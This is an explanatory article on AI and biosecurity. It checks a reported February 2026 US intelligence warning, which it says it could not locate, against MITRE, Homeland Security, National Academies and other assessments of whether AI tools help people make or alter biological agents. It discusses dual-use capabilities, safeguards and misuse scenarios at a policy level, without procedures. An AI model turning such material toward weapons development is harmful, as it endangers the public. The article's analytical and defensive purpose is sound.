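# The February 2026 US Intelligence Report on AI and Biosecurity

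## Background on AI in biology and US intelligence reporting

On 13 February 2026, a report from the leadership of the US intelligence agencies became public. It warned that people could use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tools for molecular design, simulation and data analysis to develop or alter biological agents (microorganisms, viruses and toxins that can cause disease or harm). Biologists use the same kinds of tools to search for drugs and study proteins, and specialists disagree about how dangerous the tools are.

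How serious the warning is depends partly on terminology. Intelligence analysts use "likely" and "low confidence" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and they have argued since the 1950s about what "could" should mean. Biologists distinguish sharply between designing something on a computer and making it in a laboratory.

### The Office of the Director of National Intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence community, in which it counts 18 organizations, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). ODNI's core task is to combine what the separate agencies collect and conclude, so that policymakers get a single account of a subject.

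Until 2004 a single official ran the CIA, managed the other intelligence agencies and advised the President on intelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 a national commission recommended splitting up that job, and Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence by law in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024), the Director oversees all the intelligence agencies, manages the national intelligence budget and serves as the President's principal adviser on intelligence. The Director also advises the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, where senior officials settle security policy. Military commanders and Congress regularly read the office's reports too.

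Intelligence officers are supposed to inform these readers without telling them what to do. The U.S. Intelligence Community says on its public website that it makes no policy recommendations, and its analytic rules forbid shaping a judgment to suit a policy. That separation has recently become less clear at the top of the office. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the Director, Jay Clayton, had also taken over the White House's AI portfolio. The appointment came almost eight months after the February report, so it had no bearing on how analysts wrote that document, but it does matter for anything the office publishes on AI from now on.

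### Why some reports are public and others are not

Most intelligence reporting is classified, mainly to protect "sources and methods", meaning the people who supply information and the technical means of collecting it. If a published sentence reveals that an agency has read a particular message, the agency may lose access to future messages. The Director of National Intelligence has a legal duty to prevent such disclosures.

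Intelligence reports become public in several ways, sometimes because Congress requires it. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual reports on worldwide threats*, the Director must give Congress an unclassified assessment of threats each year, and may add a classified annex only to protect sources and methods. The most recent assessment, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), appeared in March, and its foreword offers policymakers further information "in a classified setting". In other cases, officials prepare two versions of one report. For example, ODNI sent Congress a classified report on unidentified aerial phenomena and published an unclassified one, according to its *Reports & Publications* page.

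A President or an agency head can also decide to release a finished assessment. In August 2021, for example, the President and policymakers received a classified assessment of the origins of COVID-19. Within days ODNI (2021) published the assessment's key takeaways, citing both the public's interest and the need to protect sources and methods. A fuller declassified version followed.

A public intelligence report may give a conclusion without all the evidence that led to it. An outside reader who doubts a declassified judgment usually can't examine the data and methods behind it, as a scientist could with a journal article, and has only the wording to go on. The wording therefore deserves close attention.

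### Likelihood, and the meaning of "could"

American intelligence analysts learned early that ordinary words convey probabilities poorly. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent described a March 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

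Kent's remedy was to tie a small set of words to numerical ranges, and the intelligence community eventually adopted a version of it. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive governing analysis in all the agencies, requires analysts to express likelihood with terms from one of two parallel sets of seven.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
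| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Kent listed "could", which is not in the table, as a synonym of "possible", along with "may", "might" and "perhaps". He wanted analysts to keep "possible" for matters that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they had no way to estimate. He gave the example of a horse race in which any of the ten horses may possibly win, including the one with three legs. He also noted that "could" can describe a capability. An analyst might write that the Soviets could develop a certain radar, even with no evidence that they were doing so.

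On either reading, a sentence about what someone could do with AI and biology gives no probability, so readers can't infer from it that the event is likely or unlikely. Such a sentence can still be useful. Kent thought analysts should use "possible," without a modifier, to alert readers to something important enough to plan for even though no one could put odds on it. He added that the alert stops working if analysts issue it too often about things of little consequence.

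The present directive differs somewhat from Kent. It does not forbid "could", but it instructs analysts to address the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome where they can, and to make difficult judgments even at the risk of being wrong. By that standard, a warning that states only a possibility is incomplete unless the evidence supports nothing stronger.

### Confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well grounded the analyst's estimate is, based on the amount and quality of source material, the soundness of the reasoning and the analyst's understanding of the subject. The two are largely independent. A weather forecaster with a century of records can have high confidence that snow in July is very unlikely. An analyst with one informant of unknown reliability might judge that a foreign laboratory is probably working on a weapon but have low confidence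 in that judgment.

ODNI prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers easily confuse the two, but analysts still do it. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), for example, includes as a main finding that most agencies assess "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". Those agencies thought it more likely than not that nobody engineered the virus, but they considered the support for that estimate weak. Two agencies thought there was too little evidence to judge at all.

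The same assessment also shows how much agencies can disagree when the evidence is poor. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council (the ODNI group that drafts joint assessments) judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was the most likely cause. Analysts at three other agencies could not settle on either explanation. According to ODNI, the agencies disagreed largely because they weighed the available reporting and scientific publications, and the gaps in both, differently.

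In January 2025 the CIA released its own judgment that a laboratory origin for COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, again with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the finding was not based on new intelligence and that the low rating suggested evidence that was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". A headline that gave the conclusion without the rating would have misled readers. The same is true of any intelligence report on biology, because the decisive facts are often technical, missing or held in laboratories that the agencies do not control.

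### Biological agents, biosafety, biosecurity and dual use

A biological agent is a microorganism, virus or toxin that can cause disease or harm. The term is a little wider than "pathogen", which covers living microorganisms and viruses but not toxins, the poisonous substances that some organisms produce. It is much wider than "biological weapon", because hospitals and research laboratories handle biological agents every day for ordinary reasons.

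Biosafety is protection against accidents, such as a researcher becoming infected at work or a sample escaping. Laboratories grade their precautions on a scale of four biosafety levels, with the strictest containment for the most dangerous agents. Biosecurity is protection against theft, misuse and deliberate release. EU CBRN CoE (2024), a European Union program on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, likewise distinguishes the two by whether a release is unintentional or intended.

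Official usage does not always keep biosafety and biosecurity separate. The glossary in the 2021 COVID-19 assessment, for example, places both accidental and intentional release under biosecurity. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Better ventilation and training help prevent accidents but do little to stop theft, for which background checks are more useful. AI could affect both kinds of risk. The February report is about deliberate exploitation, whereas the Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) focuses on accidents, arguing that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability as AI-enabled research expands.

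Knowledge and equipment with both beneficial and harmful applications are called dual use, and much of biology is dual use. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) said that information an AI system uses to make a vaccine can also be used to create a weapon. Simple prohibition of dual-use work has little appeal as a policy because a rule broad enough to stop every harmful use would also stop much of medicine.

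### Two kinds of AI model

"AI in biology" covers two different things. The first is biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein measurements, to predict or design molecules or sequences. A pharmaceutical chemist might use one to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein involved in a disease, then look for a compound that binds to it. These tools typically produce a structure, a score or a sequence, and users need some training to choose sensible inputs and judge the results.

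A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of tasks in ordinary language. A physician might ask one to summarize the published trials of a treatment and explain why their results differ. Users do not need special vocabulary, and the model can adjust an explanation for a beginner.

The main worry about biological tools is that they could let skilled people design something they could not have designed before, while the main worry about general-purpose models is that they could help people with little skill get further than they would alone. The points of control also differ, because a chatbot's developer can train it to refuse some requests and can monitor how customers use it, while a biological tool's abilities depend heavily on the specialized data that went into it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard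 study of US biological security, treats general-purpose models, biological data and biological tools separately, with recommendations for each.

The distinction between general-purpose AI models and specialized biology software is becoming less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes science-focused chatbots that may propose new ideas and experiments beyond their assigned task. A general-purpose model that can operate specialized software for a user would combine its own accessibility with the software's precision.

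### Uplift

"Uplift" is the increase in what a person can do with AI over what the same person can do without it. A claim about uplift means little unless it specifies the people, the task, and the resources that those without AI are allowed to use.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 students attempt a routine laboratory exercise with a chatbot's help, and 40 finish it. Another 100, randomly assigned from the same class, use textbooks and a search engine, and 35 finish. The estimated uplift is five percentage points, but with groups of that size the gap could easily be due to chance. The calculation does not include the quality of the chatbot's answers. A model that passes a difficult biology exam may provide almost no uplift to a specialist who already knows the material, or to a beginner who struggles to handle the equipment. It may also provide substantial uplift on one step of a project and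 none on the next, which then becomes the obstacle.

### From a design to a physical agent

An AI model produces information, such as a sequence or a molecular structure, which cannot by itself infect or poison anyone. The Congressional Research Service notes that people must still physically produce and test any AI-generated design to learn whether it has value beyond the model's predictions, and that some designs will turn out not to be viable. That work takes materials, equipment and skill, much of it practical skill that people learn through repetition and by watching others.

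In March 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), which summarizes a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, likewise called physical production "a significant barrier". According to the Congressional Research Service, some laboratories now use AI to run experiments with little or no active human participation. This could in time lower the barrier by reducing the hands-on skill a project requires, although such laboratories still need materials, machines and an owner.

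The physical step also gives companies and governments a chance to intervene. Researchers commonly buy DNA and RNA made to order, and suppliers can check the sequence and the customer before filling an order. This practice is called synthesis screening.

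## What the February report says

Searches found neither a copy of the February report nor any news coverage of it, so this section can't describe the report's contents. Its title, issuing office, legal basis and length are unknown, and it may not exist in the form described. The date and one-sentence summary that open the background section are therefore unconfirmed. The searches did not reach the websites of congressional committees, where a report written for Congress might appear.

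ODNI's *Reports & Publications 2026* (2026) is the most likely place to find a report from the leadership of the intelligence agencies. An archived copy describes five publications, none about AI and biology. The list may be incomplete, since ODNI elsewhere counts six publications for the year. The sixth could be the Annual Threat Assessment, which came out in March and is not among the five, but that is a guess.

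ODNI's *Emergency Services* page lists a guide dated 13 February 2026 on how violent extremists carry out surveillance before an attack. A separate page of counterterrorism guidance, *Technology*, lists nothing between November 2025 and June 2026.

Specialist publications don't settle the matter. The 13 February issue of the Pandora Report, a biodefense newsletter, does not mention a US intelligence report on AI and biology, but it may have come out too early to include one. The Congressional Research Service's overview of AI and biosecurity, published nine months later in November, doesn't mention one either, but it is short and does not discuss intelligence assessments at all.

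Someone may have confused the February report with a different document. The same issue of the Pandora Report describes *Focus 2026*, the Norwegian Intelligence Service's annual threat assessment, which warns that biotechnology, AI and big data could make it easier to design new toxic substances and microorganisms. The warning attributed to the February report is similar, but nothing confirms that anyone mixed up the two. The US Annual Threat Assessment is a less likely candidate because ODNI prepared it with information available as of 14 March, a month after the February report supposedly became public.

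The unconfirmed summary says people could use AI to "develop or alter" biological agents. Developing an agent might mean creating a new one, while altering one means changing an existing one. These are different technical problems, and AI might help with one more than the other. The summary does not separate them or explain what tools for molecular design, simulation and data analysis would each contribute. It also names no country or group, cites no evidence and makes no recommendations. It does not say how likely such use is, and the word "could" may come from someone's paraphrase.

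Other official assessments and scientific evidence can still address whether AI can help people make or change biological agents, even if the February report is never found.

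## Other official warnings about AI and biological threats

Two years before the February report supposedly appeared, ODNI's National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which has since closed, paid for a public study of the same subject. MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the US government, conducted the study. Later official statements are shorter and give fewer reasons, so the MITRE study is the most useful of these documents for checking the argument behind the warnings.

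### The MITRE study of February 2024

*Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI could help someone produce a biological agent. It does not cover how an attacker might deliver the agent, which a weapon also requires. Intelligence officials commissioned the paper, but it is not an intelligence assessment, and LaLonde and colleagues state that the views are their own and not an official government position.

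The study covers chatbots and three kinds of biological AI tool, which deal with protein structure, enzymes and the chemical pathways they form, and the evolution of viruses. The authors thought chatbots were simple to use but, in some circumstances, no more helpful to research than an ordinary web search. The specialized tools were harder to use but gave more significant results. The authors singled out protein design as a real and potentially serious risk.

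How much AI matters also depends on the biological agent. LaLonde and colleagues call an agent "traditional" if someone has made a weapon of it before or if its natural properties already suit it to that use. An "enhanced" agent is one that someone has modified to be more dangerous, and a "novel" agent does not exist in nature. Enhanced agents take more expertise and equipment than traditional ones, and novel agents take more still. But governments have prepared best for traditional agents, which gives a capable attacker a reason to prefer the other two kinds. The MITRE paper concluded that AI makes enhanced and novel agents more feasible, but that they were still very difficult to produce and few organizations could do it.

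Overall, they judged that AI shortens timelines and lowers barriers, which widens the range of people who could pose a threat, but that it is "highly unlikely to provide dramatic capabilities to an unskilled actor". The main reason is that unskilled actors lack tacit knowledge, or hands-on laboratory skill. Most people also lack the materials and equipment, and in early 2024 they saw access to advanced models, training data and computing power as serious chokepoints. Another limit was that working out what a genetic sequence will do in a living organism is slow and highly technical.

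The study's comparison with web search is probably out of date, because it covered early chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google Bard as they stood in early 2024, and general-purpose models have improved enormously since then. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models scored above its expert standard on open-ended biology questions. The models still had trouble completing a genetic design task from start to finish, and the institute warned that success in a controlled test might not mean success in practice. The study's point about the need for equipment, materials and hands-on skill has aged less, because that need depends much less on how good the model is. LaLonde and colleagues expected their analysis to become outdated and recommended repeating it at least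 once a year.

They also set out to suggest indicators that the government could use to spot emerging threats. In general terms, they advised watching for the point at which someone takes knowledge from a computer into a laboratory, such as by ordering suspicious DNA or RNA. This is sensible because an order leaves a record with a supplier, whereas someone who runs a model on a private computer may leave no record that anyone else can see. Watching orders would work less well against a state, or anyone else able to make the material without a commercial supplier.

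The authors found that existing frameworks for assessing AI risk did not specifically examine biotechnology. They thought US oversight was certain to lag behind the technology and that differences between countries would make safeguards uneven.

### The Homeland Security report of April 2024

Two months after the MITRE study, the Department of Homeland Security sent President Biden a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which his October 2023 executive order on AI had required. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

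The Department of Homeland Security warned that AI may lower barriers for hostile actors at every level of sophistication. This claim is broader than MITRE's, which excluded unskilled actors. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because a barrier can fall somewhat and still be too high for a beginner, but someone who read only the Homeland Security report could easily come away more worried about amateurs than MITRE was.

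The department also pointed to weaknesses in existing US rules on biological and chemical security. It thought these weaknesses, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not.

### The US threat assessment of March 2026

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 18 March 2026, about a month after the date attached to the February report. In her opening statement, reproduced in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she discussed both AI and biological weapons but never connected them.

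Gabbard's remarks on AI were mostly about cyberattacks, competition with China and the battlefield. She told the committee that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, and that humans must remain in control of how AI is used. She came closest to discussing biology when she said that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design". In principle that includes biological weapons, but she then turned immediately to the use of AI for targeting and decision-making in recent wars.

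Gabbard said that the threat from advancing chemical and biological warfare capabilities "continues to grow". She named only North Korea in this context, saying that it maintains both kinds of weapon and "might" use them in a conflict or a clandestine attack. She did not attribute any of this to AI.

Her wording was firmer on cyberattacks. The text that ODNI (2026) supplied to the committee says AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats and gives an example from August 2025, when attackers used an AI tool in a data-extortion operation against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. The remark about weapons design includes no estimate of likelihood and no example involving biology.

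The omission may not mean much, because an opening statement covers only part of a longer document, and the agencies may have said more in writing or in a classified session. Still, if they had just issued a public warning about AI and biological agents, it is a little surprising that the Director did not repeat it in her main public testimony on threats to the country.

### MI5's warning of October 2026

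The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security agency, was much more direct. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), a Reuters summary. The headline of CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him.

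McCallum also said that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, EconoTimes reported. He was describing a danger he wanted to prepare for, and he did not announce that MI5 had uncovered such a plot.

MI5 created the AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026 to bring security and technical specialists together. The centre sits within MI5 and draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies. It is a practical response to the fact that people who know what terrorists want rarely know what an AI model can do, a problem the MITRE authors had also faced.

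Besides its misuse, McCallum described AI as a risk in itself, as he had the year before. iNFOnews' *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025) reported that he said in his October 2025 speech that AI may never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

### Who the threat is

Officials who warn about AI and biological weapons have different actors in mind. McCallum spoke of terrorists, while Gabbard named a state. LaLonde and colleagues considered both, and four of their seven illustrative scenarios involve nation states. The other three feature an amateur, a disgruntled graduate student, and terrorists or other violent groups. Only states attempt a novel agent in these scenarios. The amateur and the terrorists pursue traditional agents, and the student pursues an enhanced one.

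A terrorist group without trained biologists would first need AI to make up for the skills it lacks, the kind of help the MITRE authors thought AI was least able to give. Their reasoning therefore supports concern about states and trained insiders more than concern about terrorists, at least for the tools of early 2024.

Officials' accounts of current terrorism make this gap look wider. McCallum said that extreme right-wing terrorism in Britain "skews young", and that MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old, according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* (2026). In the United States, ODNI described Islamist groups that have turned from large, complex attacks toward spreading propaganda and inspiring individuals. Few such individuals are likely to have laboratory training. McCallum's fear is most plausible if AI has become much better at helping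 beginners with practical work, or if a group recruits someone who already has the skills.

### How likely it is, and on what evidence

None of these officials put a number on the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack. MITRE came closest when it called it "highly unlikely" that AI would give unskilled people dramatic capabilities, but that judgment does not cover attacks in general. The phrase resembles "very unlikely" in ODNI's table, but MITRE did not tie it to the probability range given there.

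McCallum could think such an attack improbable and still call it his "greatest concern," because people can reasonably worry most about an unlikely event if it would be bad enough. A hypothetical attack with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people has the same average annual toll as one that is certain to kill 1,000 people each year. A ranking of concerns combines probability and harm, so a reader can't work out either from the ranking alone.

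Officials have also made public less evidence about biological uses of AI than about other uses. MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, according to Al-Monitor. Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) describes a propaganda video with an AI-generated news anchor that Islamic State supporters made after a 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. For biological weapons, the MITRE paper offered an analysis of the tools and a set of hypothetical scenarios, and neither Gabbard nor McCallum publicly described anyone using AI to make an agent.

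The agencies may well have evidence they can't publish. But the number of officials who have voiced the concern is by itself only weak evidence for it. American and British agencies share intelligence and read the same published research, so their warnings may rest on much of the same material.

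## Scientific assessments of biological AI tools

Readers can use scientific reviews of biological AI tools to check the claim, attributed to the February report, that people could use AI to develop or alter biological agents. Whether the claim holds depends heavily on the agent.

### The National Academies study of March 2025

The National Academies are private, nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science under a charter from Congress. At the request of the Department of Defense, one of their committees reviewed biological AI tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The committee's co-chairs were Lynda Stuart, who had run a protein design institute at the University of Washington, and Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan.

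The committee was mainly concerned with agents that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic. It asked whether the tools then available could help someone design molecules such as toxins, make an existing pathogen more harmful, or design a completely new virus. It did not assess chatbots.

Tools could already design toxins and redesign known ones, according to Fuller. Toxins do not reproduce or pass from person to person, and the committee expected any harm to stay local. Tools were much weaker at modifying pathogens, and none could design a new virus. They might model a few specific features linked to virulence (how severe a disease a pathogen causes), but poor data and the complexity of biology limited them.

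In its formal conclusion, which was narrower than that last answer, the committee said that AI tools "currently cannot be used" to design from scratch and then build a transmissible agent with epidemic or pandemic potential. Its reasons were that biologists don't understand virulence well enough and that good data are scarce.

AI tools work better for molecules than for viruses largely because of what scientists can measure. Laboratories can determine a protein's three-dimensional shape, and over decades researchers have contributed several hundred thousand such structures to public collections. Models that predict protein shapes learned from those examples. How well a virus spreads among people is much harder to measure, because it depends on many features of the virus, on the people it infects and on conditions that change over time. In March 2025 the committee knew of no dataset suitable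 for training a model to design a new virus.

Gene therapy illustrates the difficulty. Doctors use certain harmless viruses, which cannot reproduce on their own, to carry treatments into a patient's cells. Researchers have unusually good data on these viruses and strong medical reasons to redesign them. Even so, the National Academies found that AI could not produce a working redesign on the first attempt, and researchers had to make and test many candidates in repeated rounds.

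Physical work was the other barrier. The committee wrote that better models would not affect the bottleneck in production, but also that AI can reduce the number of designs a laboratory has to test, perhaps to a manageable number. These statements are slightly at odds, since having fewer designs to make and test is one way to ease a bottleneck. The second seems closer to how laboratories work. AI may not replace equipment or skill, but it can reduce how much of both a project uses.

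These findings partly support the February summary's claim that people could use AI to develop or alter biological agents. The claim was already true of toxins, which count as biological agents, in March 2025. It was true only to a limited extent of altering pathogens, and the evidence did not support it for creating a new pandemic virus. A reader who associates "biological agents" with a pandemic would therefore read more into the summary than the science of that time could support.

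The committee noted that its study was not a formal risk assessment, which would also have to consider who wants to do harm, what resources they have, whether the result would work as a weapon, and how well a government could respond. Its finding that the tools cannot do this yet covers only one of the factors that determine the chance of an attack.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an earlier review of both chatbots and biological tools, reached a similar view with less evidence. It found no immediate risk from the models of December 2024, but it also found that existing studies were often speculative or weak in their methods. This criticism is probably the more important part of the review, because weak studies are poor evidence of safety as well as of risk.

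### What had changed by February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, appeared in the same month as the supposed intelligence report. Its most important biological finding is that researchers had used an AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria, not people. The report describes this as the first use of generative AI to design something on the scale of a whole genome, which is the complete genetic material of an organism or virus.

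This result makes the Academies' statement that no tool could design a new virus outdated, unless a heavily modified virus doesn't count as new. Their formal conclusion about agents with epidemic or pandemic potential still holds, because a virus that infects only bacteria can't cause a human epidemic. Infection in people involves the immune system and spread between hosts, where the committee had found knowledge and data most lacking.

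Still, the result should reduce confidence that the formal conclusion will last. The committee had listed developments that agencies should watch for, and one of them, AI design of infectious agents that can fully replicate, happened within a year if the wording is read literally.

The *International AI Safety Report* also makes the more alarming claim that some models can generate designs for new pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. It cites a single study and does not say that anyone made such a pathogen, so the claim is best read as describing only what a model can output.

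General-purpose models had also become better at helping scientists, and some could rediscover findings that researchers had made but not yet published. In one study that the report cites, a 2025 model from OpenAI did better than 94 percent of experts on a written test of solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. This result complicates the argument in the MITRE study that unskilled people lack hands-on knowledge, because some of that knowledge can evidently be put into words. Trials with people would be needed to find out whether a beginner who reads those words can do the work.

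According to the report, researchers can conclude little from such results. Researchers who tested whether AI helps people make a weapon could break national security laws or international treaties, so they usually study harmless tasks that resemble the real ones. Developers withhold some results because they are sensitive, and governments classify much of what they know about other states. Most evaluations also examine one tool at a time, although a real project might combine several. The report concluded that it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

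### The 23 percent figure

The *International AI Safety Report* states that 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high misuse potential, and that 61.5 percent of that group were fully open source, so anyone could obtain and run them.

The figure comes from an index that the research organization RAND built with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index covered 57 state-of-the-art tools. Its assessors rated 13 of them (about 23 percent) "Red", the level of highest concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that each deserves a closer individual look. The 61.5 percent corresponds to 8 of the 13 Red tools.

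The 57 tools in the index were among the most advanced, and ordinary tools would probably score lower, so the index doesn't show that nearly a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The sample is also small enough that moving three tools from Red to Amber would cut the share rated Red from 23 percent to about 18.

The rating is also a judgment of what a tool might contribute to misuse, and it does not measure how often anyone attempts it. A Red rating does not mean that the tool's designs work in a laboratory. The share of Red tools that are open source needs careful interpretation because accessibility was one of the grounds for a high rating, which made openly available tools more likely to be rated Red.

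RAND calls existing assessments mostly static and descriptive. It is building a public observatory to rate new tools as they appear, with more detailed results reserved for trusted government users. This would keep the assessments current, but checking whether the ratings are right would still require laboratory evidence, which is hard to gather legally or safely.

Few biological AI tools have any protection against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey in which 3 percent of 375 biological tools had safeguards of any kind. In a larger and newer count, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Leading general-purpose models accounted for over half of the models with safeguards. Among all other models, the share was 1.4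 percent.

These percentages sound worse than they are, because many of the models have little potential for misuse and don't need safeguards. Almost half of Epoch AI's list consists of tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, which are routine tasks in drug discovery. The count of models with safeguards may also be slightly low. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information and checked by hand every entry that reported safeguards, which removes false positives but doesn't catch safeguards the language models missed.

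Ninety-five percent of the leading general-purpose models on the list had safeguards. A few large companies make those models, while universities make most of the published biological ones, often with small teams and a strong tradition of sharing. A rule written for the large companies would miss nearly all of the specialized tools.

### Agents that operate biological tools

AI agents could combine the ease of use that the MITRE study found in chatbots with the power it found in specialized tools. An agent is a general-purpose model that can plan a task, use other software and carry out many steps with little supervision.

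Suppose a student wants to find a molecule that binds to a protein involved in a disease. Without an agent, the student needs training in both biology and computing to choose a suitable program, format the data, run the program and judge whether the results make sense. An agent may be able to do much of this work from a description of the goal in plain English.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, applies the same reasoning to misuse. Its central point is that an agent can widen access just by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists, even if it does not advance biology. The brief cites RAND research from June 2026 in which agents could already perform initial tasks of choosing and operating biological tools.

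The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this from the danger that agents and tools together could let experts do things nobody can do now. Limits on who can use an agent may stop an amateur but would barely hinder a government with its own computers and scientists.

Testing a model and a tool separately may therefore not reveal what they can do together. A biological tool that is safe in practice because only specialists can run it becomes less safe once an agent can run it for anyone. The Academies committee discussed such agents in 2025 as a future possibility.

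The brief calls its concerns preliminary, draws on conversations with experts and reports no measurements of its own. Most of its claims about misuse say that something "may" or "could" happen, without indicating how likely it is. The *International AI Safety Report* found little research on how much easier these combinations make the tools to use, and described the effect on overall risk as unclear.

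Agents may make some misuse easier to notice. A university that publishes a tool usually does not know who runs it or why. When someone uses that tool through a company's agent, the company can record what the agent does and step in. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of monitoring and says it should cover a whole series of actions, since a single request may reveal little. It also reports that safeguards built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough on their own. However, monitoring would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

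### Assessments from later in 2026

No major scientific body appears to have formally revised the Academies' conclusion by December 2026. Teran (2026) found "steady, incremental progress" in biological AI tools since the previous scan in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a spring review published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Teran also thought coding agents had matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. This is consistent with access changing faster than the underlying science, although a spring assessment is already rather old for this field.

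Assessments became more urgent over the summer. In August, Pappas's Scientific American article *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* reported that research was outpacing the rules for AI-designed biology. A month later, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that the creation of new viruses with AI called for several layers of defense. Guerra wanted these in place before AI-enabled bioweapons capabilities become "undeniably advanced", which implies that the capabilities were not yet that advanced.

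Advisory bodies have responded by widening their plans. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which advises on US policy, held a public meeting on AI in June. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which the commission published in July, added AI to its list of technology priorities, citing both the risks and the benefits for detecting and treating disease. The National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents* describes a committee they have formed on preparedness for new threat agents that AI and other technologies might enable. The committee's subject suggests that the Academies take this possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that the capability exists.

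The 2025 conclusion therefore still seems the best starting point for pandemic agents, but it deserves less confidence than it did when the committee wrote it. The committee assessed the tools of that time and based its conclusion on gaps in knowledge and data. Researchers can fill those gaps and have good medical reasons to do so.

### The proposal to restrict some data

If a lack of data limits the tools, one way to prevent a dangerous ability is to control the data that would create it. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) made this case in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February. Co-author Michael Imperiale had co-chaired the Academies committee.

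The proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists in 1975 agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the abstract of a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, however, the researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls, and the paper's authors then designed a specific scheme to implement it. Support for the scheme itself may therefore be narrower than Axios reported.

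The scheme sorts pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" by how much each type could add to a model's dangerous abilities, with tighter restrictions at higher levels. Most biological data would stay open. The main concern is data that connect a virus's genetics to traits such as how easily it spreads. The authors compare their proposed controls to those on sensitive health records.

Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a co-author, gave Axios several reasons. Some developers already leave virus data out of training voluntarily, but without expert guidance they have to guess which data matter. Leaving the data out also achieves little if they remain online, because someone else can train the finished model further on them. Pannu would give legitimate researchers access and end anonymous downloads. She doesn't claim to know when a disaster might happen, but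 argues that preventing the worst case is worthwhile anyway.

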